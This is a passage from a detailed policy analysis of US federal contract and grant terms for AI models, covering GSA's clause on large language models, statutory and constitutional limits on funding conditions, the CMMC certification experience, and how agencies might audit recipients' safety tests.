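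The testing right is probably the most valuable safety term in the clause because it doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty. The final version also lets the government suspend use of the model at any time. But the clause doesn't require agencies to run safety tests, and most would need help from CAISI or an outside evaluator because they have nobody who could design a good one.

The seven-day notice requirement also remains. The vendor must report any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less accurate. The March wording counted the seven days from when the vendor identified the change, so an agency could be using a less safe model for a week or more before the vendor notified it.

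The notice is also triggered by changes to a model's guardrails, not its abilities. A vendor might not have to report an upgrade that made a model much better at finding security flaws but left its refusals unchanged. The clause's accident reporting has a similar gap. The March and June drafts required vendors to report security incidents within 72 hours, and the March draft took its definition of an incident from federal cybersecurity law. That definition covers stolen data, but probably not a chatbot that explains how to culture a dangerous pathogen.

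The 25% cap applies to decommissioning costs, the cost of removing the system after the government ends a contract for cause. If an agency ends a $4 million order for cause, the vendor owes at most $1 million. GSA's first deal for Claude, in August 2025, charged a nominal $1, so the cap would be 25 cents. Newer deals involve more money. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA replaced the nominal price with a 40% discount on usage in October 2026. Even so, vendors probably worry more about losing the government as a customer than about decommissioning costs.

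### How the clause treats open models

The final version separates open models by how much the developer publishes. Anyone can inspect the architecture, weights, code and datasets of a "fully open model". An "open-weight model" comes with public weights but not the training code and data. GSA also defines an "open-LLM component", meaning open-source software that forms part of a model.

A contractor that uses a fully open model or an open-source component doesn't have to pass the limits on foreign control down to the developer. Open-weight models don't get this exception. GSA's distinction makes some sense because someone who can read the training data has a better chance of finding a hidden flaw than someone who has only the weights. But it doesn't address misuse, since a fully open model is at least as easy to retrain for harmful purposes as an open-weight one.

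The clause's other duties pass to a subcontractor only if it handles government data. If a software company downloads an open-weight model, runs it on its own servers and sells the service to an agency, the model's developer never sees the agency's data, so none of the clause applies to the developer. That is fair to a developer who may not know the contract exists. But the organisation with the most control over the model's safety then has no duties under it, and the software company has to answer for a model it didn't train.

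### The argument over the drafts

Civil liberties groups and the AI industry both disliked the March draft, for partly overlapping reasons. Four civil liberties groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), argued in joint comments that many provisions "would make AI tools less safe" by requiring them to answer regardless of the risk. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told MeriTalk that the result would be "the worst of both worlds", with vendors removing safeguards and responsible companies no longer selling to the government. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, also objected that the draft would override vendors' guardrails.

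Critics of the ban on refusals were right. Government users make mistakes and attackers steal their accounts, so a federal customer needs safeguards as much as any other customer. The "any lawful purpose" licence is harder to judge, because the government can reasonably argue that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how it uses a lawful product. But such a licence doesn't require the vendor to disable its safeguards, so GSA could have kept the licence without the ban on refusals.

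Trade groups shared some of these concerns. Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks* (2026) reports that they thought the "any lawful" language could lead to misuse. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that the draft could hold back the government's adoption of AI.

Many of the industry's other objections were about vague wording and cost. The March draft applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" but never defined the term. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, called the ban on foreign components "overly broad", noting that even American companies rely on foreign developers, training data and open-source software. A strict reading of the ban could have excluded nearly every large model on the market.

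The June draft fixed some of these problems, but the dispute continued. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but found the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. It asked for a phased start and a lighter compliance burden. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had serious objections, including that the draft might exclude open-source AI. Nvidia argued that the duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final flow-down rule roughly follows that approach.

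GSA's main stated reason for the clause was to protect government data as agencies rapidly adopted LLMs. It also worried about foreign control. In its questions to the public, it raised the possibility that someone could covertly change a model, and so affect government decisions, while the contractor stayed the same. GSA could have issued the deviation without a long consultation. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the notice that accompanied the June draft, explained that the issue was complex enough to seek comments before acting further. A spokesperson later said that the changes would reduce duplicate compliance work and make the terms more commercially workable.

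Most critics preferred the final version. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Anex-Ries calls it "a significant improvement", though he and others still worry about how officials might use the language on ideological content. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, sees many improvements but thinks some terms could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

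The consultation improved the clause, and it took only about seven months from the March draft to the effective date. An agency writing a safety clause could reasonably copy the process and publish a draft before issuing the deviation. It should expect companies to object most strongly to duties on model developers, since GSA dropped its separate duties for developers between June and September.

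### Terms about the product and terms about development

A product term governs what the government receives and how it works, while a development term governs how the company makes the model, such as which data it uses, when it runs tests during training, or how it protects the weights. One test is whether the company could comply with the term by changing only the government's version of the product and its documentation.

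By that measure, nearly everything in GSA's clause is a product term. The company can let the government test its version of the model, report weaker guardrails and keep federal data separate without changing how it trains its models. OMB's disclosures are product terms too. Some reveal how the company trained the model, but they don't require different training.

The clearest development term is the final clause's duty to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model for accuracy and objectivity. The earlier drafts required vendors to ensure models were "developed and monitored" according to the neutrality principles, which also applied to training. The drafts' ban on training with government data also governs development, but its purpose is confidentiality, and a company can comply by leaving the data out.

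The duty to train for accuracy is weak in practice. Any company that sells a chatbot already tries to make it accurate, and the government would struggle to prove that the company's efforts were unreasonable without seeing how it trained the model. The wording is still a useful precedent, because GSA has accepted that a purchase clause can cover training. An agency could use the same wording to require reasonable efforts to train a model not to help with cyberattacks. "Reasonable efforts" would still be hard to enforce, and a requirement to run a named kind of test and report the result would be easier to check.

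M-26-04 goes further when an agency builds a model itself. OMB expects the agency to document how it trained and evaluated the model, and whether it continues to evaluate it. These expectations cover the same truthfulness and neutrality principles, but an agency could add safety tests to the documentation at little extra cost.

Even a contract for a finished model can affect later ones, because companies now sell access to a series of models and the next one may be in training while the contract runs. Under the March draft, vendors would make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. The government could use a safety clause to require tests on each new version during those 30 days, or to ask the company to run certain tests before it finishes training. Most vendors could accept testing during the 30 days as a product term,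 but testing before training ends would affect every customer's model, and a company would probably want a large contract in return.

### Adapting the clause for invented award C

None of these rules would automatically apply to invented award C, the $200 million defence agreement. OMB's memo exempts national security systems, and GSA's clause covers only GSA's contracts. The defence department would therefore have to negotiate every safety term. GSA's wording is a good starting point because the company may already have accepted it elsewhere. The table lists suggested changes.

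| GSA's clause | Version for invented award C |
|---|---|
| The government may test the model it is using | The department may also test the base model, with its safeguards switched off |
| The company reports weaker guardrails within seven days | The company reports them 14 days before deployment, along with any large gain in dangerous abilities |
| The company makes reasonable efforts to train for accuracy | The company tests the military version at agreed points during fine-tuning and reports the results |
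| Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data | Duties also pass to subcontractors that train the military version or store its weights |

The advance notice needs an exception for urgent security fixes, because a company shouldn't have to leave a known flaw open for two weeks.

Only the tests during fine-tuning are a development term, and they should be fairly easy to negotiate. The company does the fine-tuning for the department, with the department's money, so the tests don't interfere with the company's commercial models. The base model has already been trained, so the department can only ask for the old test results and run its own tests.

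If the company wants to move the military version to a newer base model partway through the agreement, the department could again set a condition by refusing to pay for the change until the company shows that it tested the new base model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to anyone. The company could decline and keep supplying the old model, but neither side would want that for long because AI advances so quickly.

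## Legal authority and constitutional limits

An agency can attach a safety condition to funding only if a statute supports it, the agency completes any required public consultation, and the condition is constitutional. Courts have had little chance to rule on safety conditions for AI, so the best recent guidance comes from disputes over grants for homelessness, transport and medical research.

### Finding a statute for a grant term

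The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the rules that govern a grant, with the programme's own statute at the top, followed by federal regulations, and then by agency guidance and the terms of the award. The President can use an executive order to direct how agencies use the powers Congress gave them, but can't replace the statute or give agencies new powers.

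The Ninth Circuit applied this strictly in *County of King v. Turner* (2026). In early 2025 the housing and transportation departments, following several executive orders, added conditions to grants they had already awarded to 31 cities, counties and local agencies. One condition barred recipients from using homelessness grants to promote "gender ideology". On appeal, the housing department relied on a clause that lets it set terms to run the programme "in an effective and efficient manner".

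The court read that clause as covering terms that help the programme achieve what Congress wanted, such as ending homelessness, but not terms based only on the President's disagreement with how recipients did the work. The court kept most of a preliminary injunction in place, though one of the three judges would have allowed most of the conditions.

This reasoning supports safety testing fairly well. A project to build a public biological model has partly failed if the model is too dangerous to release, so testing it helps the project succeed. The National Science Foundation's founding statute gives it broad power to arrange scientific work, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed it to consider risks to society when reviewing proposals. Neither law mentions testing models, but testing the funded model fits the purpose of both, while requiring the recipient to withdraw an unrelated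 chatbot does not.

The government-wide grant rules also let an agency add conditions for a recipient it considers risky, such as extra reports, prior approval, or a hold on the next phase of work until the recipient shows acceptable performance. An agency could use this power on a team with poor computer security, but it's a weak basis for imposing a standing duty on every team that trains a biological model.

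### The Procurement Act

Presidents usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act, to put the same term in every federal contract. Congress passed it to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying, and it lets the President set policies he considers necessary to carry it out. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit upheld President Carter's wage and price limits for contractors. The court found that the limits were linked closely enough to economy and efficiency because they could hold down what the government paid.

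In 2021 President Biden used the same Act to require contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19 and to pay them at least $15 an hour. Appeals courts disagreed with one another about whether each requirement was lawful.

| Court and year | Requirement | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit, 2022 | Vaccination | Against the government | The Act contains nothing close to a vaccine mandate |
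| Fifth Circuit, 2022 | Vaccination | Against the government | A decision this important needs clear approval from Congress |
| Sixth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccination | Against the government | The Act is about how the government buys, not how contractors run their workforces |
| Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccination | For the government, but the court later vacated the ruling as moot | The President was acting as a customer and wanted to avoid delays from illness |
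| Tenth Circuit, 2024 | Minimum wage | For the government | Better-paid staff may be more productive |
| Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Minimum wage | Against the government | The Act's statement of purpose doesn't grant any power |
| Fifth Circuit, 2025 | Minimum wage | For the government | The Act's broad wording covers pay |

Much of the split comes from the phrase "economical and efficient". Some judges treat it as the test, under which a President only has to show a reasonable link between the requirement and better purchasing. Others treat it as an introduction and look for a specific provision elsewhere in the Act. Courts also worry more about requirements that reach far into private life. The Fifth Circuit objected to controlling the medical choices of individual workers but accepted a rule about what employers pay. The Supreme Court never resolved the split. President Biden ended the vaccine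 mandate in May 2023, and President Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025.

Under all of these readings, a contract clause is safest when it concerns the product the government is buying. An agency that tests the model it will use learns whether it is getting what it paid for. An order requiring every AI contractor to test all its models for the ability to help design viruses would be much easier to challenge, because most of those models are unrelated to the government's purchase. A duty to protect the weights of a model that agencies use is probably defensible, since a thief could study a stolen copy to find ways to attack those agencies.

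Even without a presidential order, an agency may restrict competition only as far as its needs require, so a vendor could protest that a testing requirement in a solicitation exceeds those needs. Invented award C mostly avoids these problems because a separate statute lets the defence department negotiate prototype agreements and the company consents to each term.

### Public comment and changes to existing awards

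The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take public comments, but it exempts rules on grants and contracts. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, gave up this exemption in 1971 but reclaimed it in March 2025, so NIH could now probably add an AI testing term without public comment. Major purchasing rules still need comments under a different statute. A court can strike down a term that an agency adopts without a good explanation, so consulting people first is often worth the delay.

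Changing existing awards is harder than setting conditions on new ones. *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 7 August 2025, directs agencies to revise existing discretionary grants "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The revised terms would let agencies end a grant immediately for convenience, meaning even if the recipient has broken no rule. The order also requires senior political appointees to review new awards and treats peer review as advisory.

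Parts of the order could directly affect AI safety terms. It bars discretionary awards for initiatives that "compromise public safety", which an agency could cite as a reason for testing dangerous models, though the agency would still need statutory authority. The order also limits funding notices to what agencies need to evaluate applications, so a long safety questionnaire might be rejected in review.

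The phrase "permitted by law" is important here. In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the administration couldn't use a policy change to alter the terms of awarded grants and then cancel them, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. The Ninth Circuit also criticised the housing and transportation departments for imposing their conditions long after awarding the money. Getting the recipient's consent is therefore the safer way to add a new safety term to an existing award.

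### OMB's proposed grant rule

On 29 May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed a rewrite of the government-wide grant rules. The current rules describe themselves as guidance, although at least 35 departments and agencies have adopted them as regulations. The Congressional Research Service explains that the proposal would make the rules themselves binding, and that later changes by OMB would apply automatically to every participating agency. Senior appointees would check that awards advance the President's priorities where applicable. An agency could suspend or end an award whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest.

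The automatic updates could make an AI safety condition much easier to introduce. OMB could write one testing term, take comments once and apply it across the government, instead of having each agency write its own. But the broader power to end awards would make recipients wary of long projects. A team is less likely to build an expensive testing system if its grant could be ended next month for an unrelated reason.

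OMB's proposed change to federal grant rules drew almost half a million responses, and Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports that opponents were threatening to sue. OMB had planned to finish the rule by 1 October and apply it to new awards after that date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *OMB Proposed Rule Would Codify Trump Administration Policy Requirements*. Congress blocked the rule, and any substantially similar one, until 11 December. The block was part of a stopgap funding law that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, as Nonprofit Brief reports.

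The block doesn't clearly stop other agencies from copying parts of the proposal. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the rule, reports in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that NSF removed provisions based only on OMB's proposal from its draft grant policy, but that other agencies are still adopting parts of it. Stone (2026) reports in *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* that the Education Department, for example, has its own new rules that would give it more freedom to end grants in progress. In early December, the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warned that none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block. Unless Congress acts, OMB can finalise the rule from 12 December.

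### What the government may ask for in return for money

A statute can authorize a funding condition that still violates the Constitution. The government doesn't have to give anyone a grant, but it can't always require applicants to give up a constitutional right to get one. For AI developers, the right most at stake is freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has developed the relevant rules over several cases.

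The government may choose what it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), clinics that received federal family-planning money challenged a ban on abortion counselling in funded projects. The Court upheld the ban because the clinics could still provide counselling through a separate programme with other money.

The government may also attach a condition to funding if it could constitutionally impose the same requirement directly. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) concerned a law that denied federal funds to a university if any part of it refused military recruiters the access it gave other employers. A group of law schools argued that the law forced them to support a policy they opposed. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the law controlled what the schools did and left them free to criticise the military. Congress could have required the schools to admit the recruiters even if it had offered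 them no money.

The government can't use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), organisations fighting HIV/AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal funds. The Court struck down the requirement because an organisation can't profess a belief while working on its federal project and disown it everywhere else. Chief Justice Roberts admitted that the line between conditions inside and outside a programme was "hardly clear", because the government can always define a programme to include the condition.

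### Testing, publishing and private models

A duty to test a model is easy to defend under these cases. Running a test is conduct, like allowing military recruiters on campus, and the developer remains free to say that the test is useless. Congress could presumably also require the test directly, under its power over interstate commerce.

The government can ask for reports on work it funds, so requiring a developer to publish a score and a description of the method should be lawful. Requiring the developer to state, in its own name, that its model is a danger to society is riskier. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment because it made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The judges saw this as forcing companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. An award term should therefore require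 the developer to report facts and leave the interpretation to the agency.

A hold on release raises more doubt than either of these. In 1991 Stanford University refused an NIH contract clause that restricted publication of preliminary findings from research on an artificial heart device. A federal trial court held the clause unconstitutional, finding its wording too vague and distinguishing *Rust* partly because the restriction applied wherever the researchers spoke about the work.

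The hold in hypothetical award B is narrower. It covers model weights, sets the threshold in advance, and gives the developer a deadline and an appeal. The agency would also argue that the weights are a file of numbers, not an academic paper. But some courts have treated computer code as speech, so the award should state that researchers may publish their scientific findings while the weights are on hold.

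Conditions are hardest to defend when they cover models built with private money. *FAIR* suggests that a duty of conduct can cover a whole university, so a requirement to test privately funded models could survive a free-speech challenge. A requirement to withhold those models is much more doubtful, because it may restrict expression in work that the government didn't fund. Congress also set the university-wide rule in *FAIR* by statute, and most AI programmes have no statute like that.

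The sample term for hypothetical award B goes too far because its hold also covers the recipient's privately funded virus models. Without clearer authority from Congress, the agency should limit the hold to the funded model and versions derived from it. The agency could ask for testing and notice for the recipient's other virus models, but it should expect some recipients to challenge even that.

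### Conditions on states

States have extra protection because the Constitution leaves them powers that Congress can't take away. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a funding condition on a state must serve the general welfare, be unambiguous, relate to the purpose of the money and not require anything unconstitutional. The Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it rejected a threat to take all the Medicaid money of any state that refused to expand the programme, because that money made up more than 10% of a typical state's budget and the states had no real choice.

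Many AI grants go to public universities, which usually count as part of the state. Losing a $20 million award wouldn't coerce a state, but the funding condition could violate the requirement for clear terms. If a public university agrees to follow whatever testing standard the agency adopts later, a court may decide that the university couldn't have known what it was accepting. The award should name the standard, limit how far it can change and let the university withdraw.

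The condition must also relate to the purpose of the money. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Emergency Management Agency couldn't tie counterterrorism grants to how local governments run elections, according to Law360's *FEMA Can't Tie Grant Funds To Election Process, Court Says*. That ruling was about the agency's authority, but a distant link between a grant and its condition is also a problem under *Dole*. This problem might affect a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to consider making some grants conditional on states not enforcing AI laws he opposed. A requirement to test an AI model is much more closely related to a grant that pays for that model.

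### The diversity certifications

The largest current test of certification terms concerns diversity, equity and inclusion programmes rather than AI. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to add two terms to every grant and contract. Recipients must certify that they don't run any such programmes that break federal antidiscrimination law. They must also agree that their compliance with that law is material to the government's payment decisions, which would help the government sue them for fraud.

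In February 2026, the Fourth Circuit lifted an injunction against the certification. The plaintiffs had challenged the order as a whole on free-speech grounds, and the court said nobody has a constitutional right to run a programme that breaks the law. The judges were uneasy that the certification also covered programmes that receive no federal money, but left recipients to challenge particular enforcement decisions. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) sent the opinion to the Ninth Circuit three days later as support in a similar case.

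In August the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government on much of the same wording. The court held that an agency may ask for a promise that the funded programme follows antidiscrimination law, but that Congress hadn't authorised a promise about everything the recipient does. It also found the agreement on materiality probably unlawful, because judges have to apply the statute's own definition to the facts of each case. The decisions don't strictly conflict, since the Fourth Circuit considered free speech and the Ninth Circuit considered the agencies' statutory powers. But a university in Maryland may now have to accept wording that a city in California can refuse.

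A March 2026 order also requires contractors to disavow racially discriminatory diversity activities. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., sued over it in June, as Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal* reports. In October, a Maryland judge in a separate challenge refused to block the order, finding that the challengers hadn't shown that it likely violated free speech, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*.

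An AI attestation can avoid most of these arguments if it is specific. "We ran the agreed tests on this model on 3 May and reported every result" is easier to defend and to check than "we comply with all applicable AI safety laws". The agency can announce that it will read the test report before each payment, and then do so, instead of making the recipient agree that the statement is material. OMB recommends a materiality label in contracts for language models. The Ninth Circuit's ruling was about grants, but a vendor could make a similar argument.

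### Where a recipient can sue

A recipient that loses its award may need to sue in two courts. Federal district courts can set aside unlawful agency policies, but the Tucker Act sends most contract claims for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. Judges have struggled to decide whether a cancelled grant is an unlawful policy or a broken contract.

In 2025 NIH cancelled hundreds of grants on subjects such as diversity and gender identity, and a district judge in Massachusetts ruled against both the cancellations and the guidance behind them. In August the Supreme Court issued an emergency order in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. The Court voted 5 to 4 to let NIH stop paying the grants, worth about $783 million, because the district court probably had no power over the cancellations. It also voted 5 to 4 to leave the ruling against the guidance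 in place. Only Justice Amy Coney Barrett was in both majorities. The order is not a final decision, but lower courts have to give it weight.

In June 2026, a federal court in Illinois sent a dispute over two education grants to the Court of Federal Claims but thought it could probably still hear the First Amendment claims, according to Law360's *Ill. Judge Says Claims Court Must Hear DEI Grant Fight*. Those claims may be hard to win. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that appeals judges in November doubted that cuts to an Illinois non-profit's education grants were viewpoint discrimination.

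The choice of court affects which remedies a recipient can get. The Court of Federal Claims mostly awards money and rarely orders an agency to restart a project. If the agency ends the hypothetical award B halfway through the main training run, a payment two years later won't bring back the staff or the lead over rivals. The recipient is better off challenging a condition in district court before signing, or as soon as the agency tries to add it, as the local governments did in the Ninth Circuit case.

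Ordinary contractors take their claims to the contracting officer, and then to an appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims. The rules for other transactions are less settled, so invented award C should set out its own disputes procedure. Invented award D promises computing time but no money, so a district court is probably the more natural place for its recipient to seek restored access, though the government might still argue that the dispute is really about a contract.

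## Checking whether recipients comply

A lawful award term does little good if nobody checks that the recipient follows it. Invented award B, for example, requires the recipient to retrain a copy of its biological model on human-virus genomes and test the copy before release. A team running late might skip that step, or do it badly, and still report that the model passed. An agency has four main ways to check whether a recipient has complied.

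| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the recipient | Problems the recipient knows about and admits | Lies and honest mistakes | A little of the recipient's time, unless it must assess itself first |
| Review by the recipient's own committee | Weak plans and misread rules | Anything the team leaves out of its paperwork | Committee members' time |
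| Audit by the agency | Missing records, and claims that don't match the records | Projects the agency doesn't select | Skilled government staff |
| Certification by an outside assessor | Gaps in the recipient's systems and procedures | Changes after the assessor leaves | Fees and preparation, usually paid by the recipient |

An attestation is a weak check, but it makes a named person responsible and can support a fraud claim later. The other methods cost more because someone has to look at evidence. In its cybersecurity rules for contractors, the defence department has tried both self-assessment and outside certification on a very large scale.

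### Years of self-assessment

Defence contractors often keep sensitive government information, such as technical drawings, on their own computers. Much of it is "controlled unclassified information", which isn't secret but must be protected under law or government policy. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that since 2016 the defence department has required contractors holding this information to meet 110 security requirements. These come from NIST SP 800-171, the standard that NIH also applies to its genetic data, and cover areas such as login security, activity logs and software updates. Subcontractors must meet them too.

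For years the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. In 2019 its Inspector General audited a group of them and found that they didn't consistently meet the requirements. Some lacked basic protections such as strong passwords and multi-factor login.

The department then asked for more detailed claims. An interim rule of September 2020, which Department of Defense (2025) describes as a way to assess contractors' security, required companies to score themselves and submit the result. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it hasn't met, so a poor score can be well below zero. These scores are easier to compare than signatures, but they still depend on the company's own assessment.

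*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that these scores reached a record high in August 2026, while contractors themselves questioned their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports similar findings from surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell security or compliance services, so they have some interest in finding a problem.

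The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits outside assessors, had to meet the same standard itself. It admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice and government assessments that followed. It explains that IT staff are reporting on their own work, and that their managers may treat any gap as poor performance. The Cyber AB has an interest in making this argument, since its existence depends on outside certification, but the explanation is convincing and applies equally well to a team testing its own AI model.

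### The move to outside certification

In 2020 the Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors were meeting requirements they had already accepted. Companies complained about the cost and complexity, and in 2021 the department announced a simpler version with three levels. It issued the main rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), in October 2024 and began adding the requirement to contracts on 10 November 2025.

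| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the contractor |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

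Contractors must also affirm every year that they still comply. The outside assessors are private organisations that must pass a government assessment before they can certify contractors.

The number of companies is a serious problem. GAO counts about 200,000 in the defence supply chain, roughly three-quarters of them small. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), the department expected about 35% to need an outside certificate and only 2% to qualify for self-assessment at Level 2. The 35% would need about 70,000 certificates every three years, or about 23,000 a year.

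In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. By August 2026, The Cyber AB counted more than 110 organisations and 1,100 assessors, but the organisations had certified only about 2,000 contractors since early 2025. Most contractors didn't need a certificate yet, so assessors could probably have done more, and The Cyber AB expected to have enough capacity by the end of 2028. Even so, each of the 110 organisations would have to complete about four assessments a week to meet full demand.

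The planned phase-in made this harder by leaving most companies until last. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* gives the official estimates for small firms, which rise from 1,104 in the first year to 18,554 in the third and 229,818 in the fourth. These estimates are rough, since the last exceeds GAO's count of companies of all sizes. GAO found in March 2026 that the department hadn't planned for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could waive the requirement, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

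### What certification costs

The department estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. DefenseScoop reported official estimates that a self-assessment would cost a small firm nearly $6,000 at Level 1 and more than $37,000 at Level 2.

These figures leave out the cost of meeting the standard. SBA (2026), the federal agency for small businesses, estimates that a small firm's total compliance cost can reach about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. The agency strongly supported suspending the programme, so its estimates may be high. If they are roughly right, a firm that assessed itself would still pay about two-thirds of the cost, so dropping the outside assessment would save much less than dropping the security requirements.

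The Cyber AB's own compliance costs included outside IT support, special software licences and a practice assessment, and its staff wrote many policies and procedures. It considers much of this documentation excessive for the security it provides. It got the most protection from multi-factor login, limits on who can access what, activity monitoring and prompt software updates. An agency could keep AI compliance costs down by asking for evidence of a few important tests instead of a written policy on every subject.

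Certification also ties everyone to an old version of the rules. NIST published a new revision of its standard in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous one, from 2020. Officials at the accreditation bodies told GAO that updating training and exams could take up to a year after the rules change. A similar delay would do more harm in AI, where tests go out of date faster.

### Where the programme stands after November 2026

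Outside certification was due to become a general requirement, known as Phase II, on 10 November 2026. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) suspended it on 13 July, arguing that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The 110 requirements still apply, and the department checks compliance through self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments.

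Contracting officers had to remove the requirement for outside or government certification from new solicitations. They also had to remove it from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change, according to Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The blog adds that a contractor's score may now matter more because it could become evidence in a fraud case.

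A task force had 60 days to review the programme. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, promised to publish the task force's report. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the department received more than 1,100 responses from industry. More than half supported the pause, which isn't surprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for certificates.

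Davies also raised a more basic objection, telling a conference that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment covers only one moment while attacks change constantly. She added that CMMC didn't address the security of factory machinery at all. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argues against loosening the standard. CMMC also covers universities that do defence research. Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, reports that their technology association asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts.

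In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The 10 November deadline passed, and no replacement for Phase II seems to have taken effect by early December. Most contractors are still assessing themselves, seven years after the Inspector General found that they weren't meeting the requirements.

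An agency that funds AI could avoid much of this trouble because it has far fewer recipients to check. It could start with the handful that train covered models and add others only when enough qualified assessors exist. People who can evaluate a biological model would probably be much harder to recruit than people who can inspect a password policy.

### Signed statements and random audits

The July 2026 policy on dangerous biology uses a cheaper method. The scientist first states in writing whether the policy covers the project. An official at the institution then certifies that the application is accurate, and the institution attests that someone has evaluated the proposal and that the scientist's answer is correct. For approved projects that went to the national review body, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the team is following its safety plan.

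Funding agencies review the attestations for every proposal they are considering. The U.S. government then allows the national review body to randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations (statements that a project doesn't fall under the policy) each year. The review body could audit far fewer or none.

An invented example shows how much such an audit would find. Suppose that scientists submit 1,000 negative attestations in a year, and that 40 of them are false and have got past both the institutions and the agencies. The review body audits 250 at random, which will include about 10 of the false ones. If the reviewers recognise 60% of those, they find 6. In general:

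share found = share audited × share recognised = 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15

The audit finds 15% of the false attestations, and 34 of the 40 projects go ahead. Better reviewers can't help much, because even perfect ones would find only a quarter of the false attestations. If each audit takes two working days, the 250 audits need 500 working days, or a little more than two full-time reviewers for a year.

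If the scientists had to attest every year for three years, the chance of catching a false statement would rise to between 35% and 39%. The figure depends on whether a reviewer who misses the problem one year would miss it again the next. Choosing the riskiest projects to audit could help more. If the audited quarter contained half of the false attestations, the same reviewers would find 30% of all false attestations in a single year.

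The agency should still choose some projects at random, because random audits also show how common false statements are. In the example, finding 6 false statements when audits catch 15% implies a total of about 40. To make this estimate, the agency needs to know how often its reviewers detect a false statement, which it could measure by secretly adding a few made-up false cases to their files.

A 15% chance of discovery may still deter people who know they are lying, if the penalty is large enough. It does little about scientists who misunderstand the definition, and they may be more common when the definition is this vague.

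Random audits suit large numbers of small awards like hypothetical award A. Each team could attest that it won't train a covered model, and auditors could check that statement against the project's computing budget in an hour or two. An agency should check every recipient of awards like B, C and D, because there are few of them and much is at stake in each award.

### What an AI auditor would need to see

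An auditor can learn very little from a test report alone about whether the recipient ran the tests properly. To check the report, the auditor would need four kinds of evidence.

Training logs record the data, settings and saved copies of the model. For the invented award B, they would help an auditor confirm that the team tested the model halfway through training, as the term requires. The auditor could also search the list of training files for human-virus genomes. But the team writes the logs and could edit them, so the award should require it to send the agency a digital fingerprint of each log at fixed intervals. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes.

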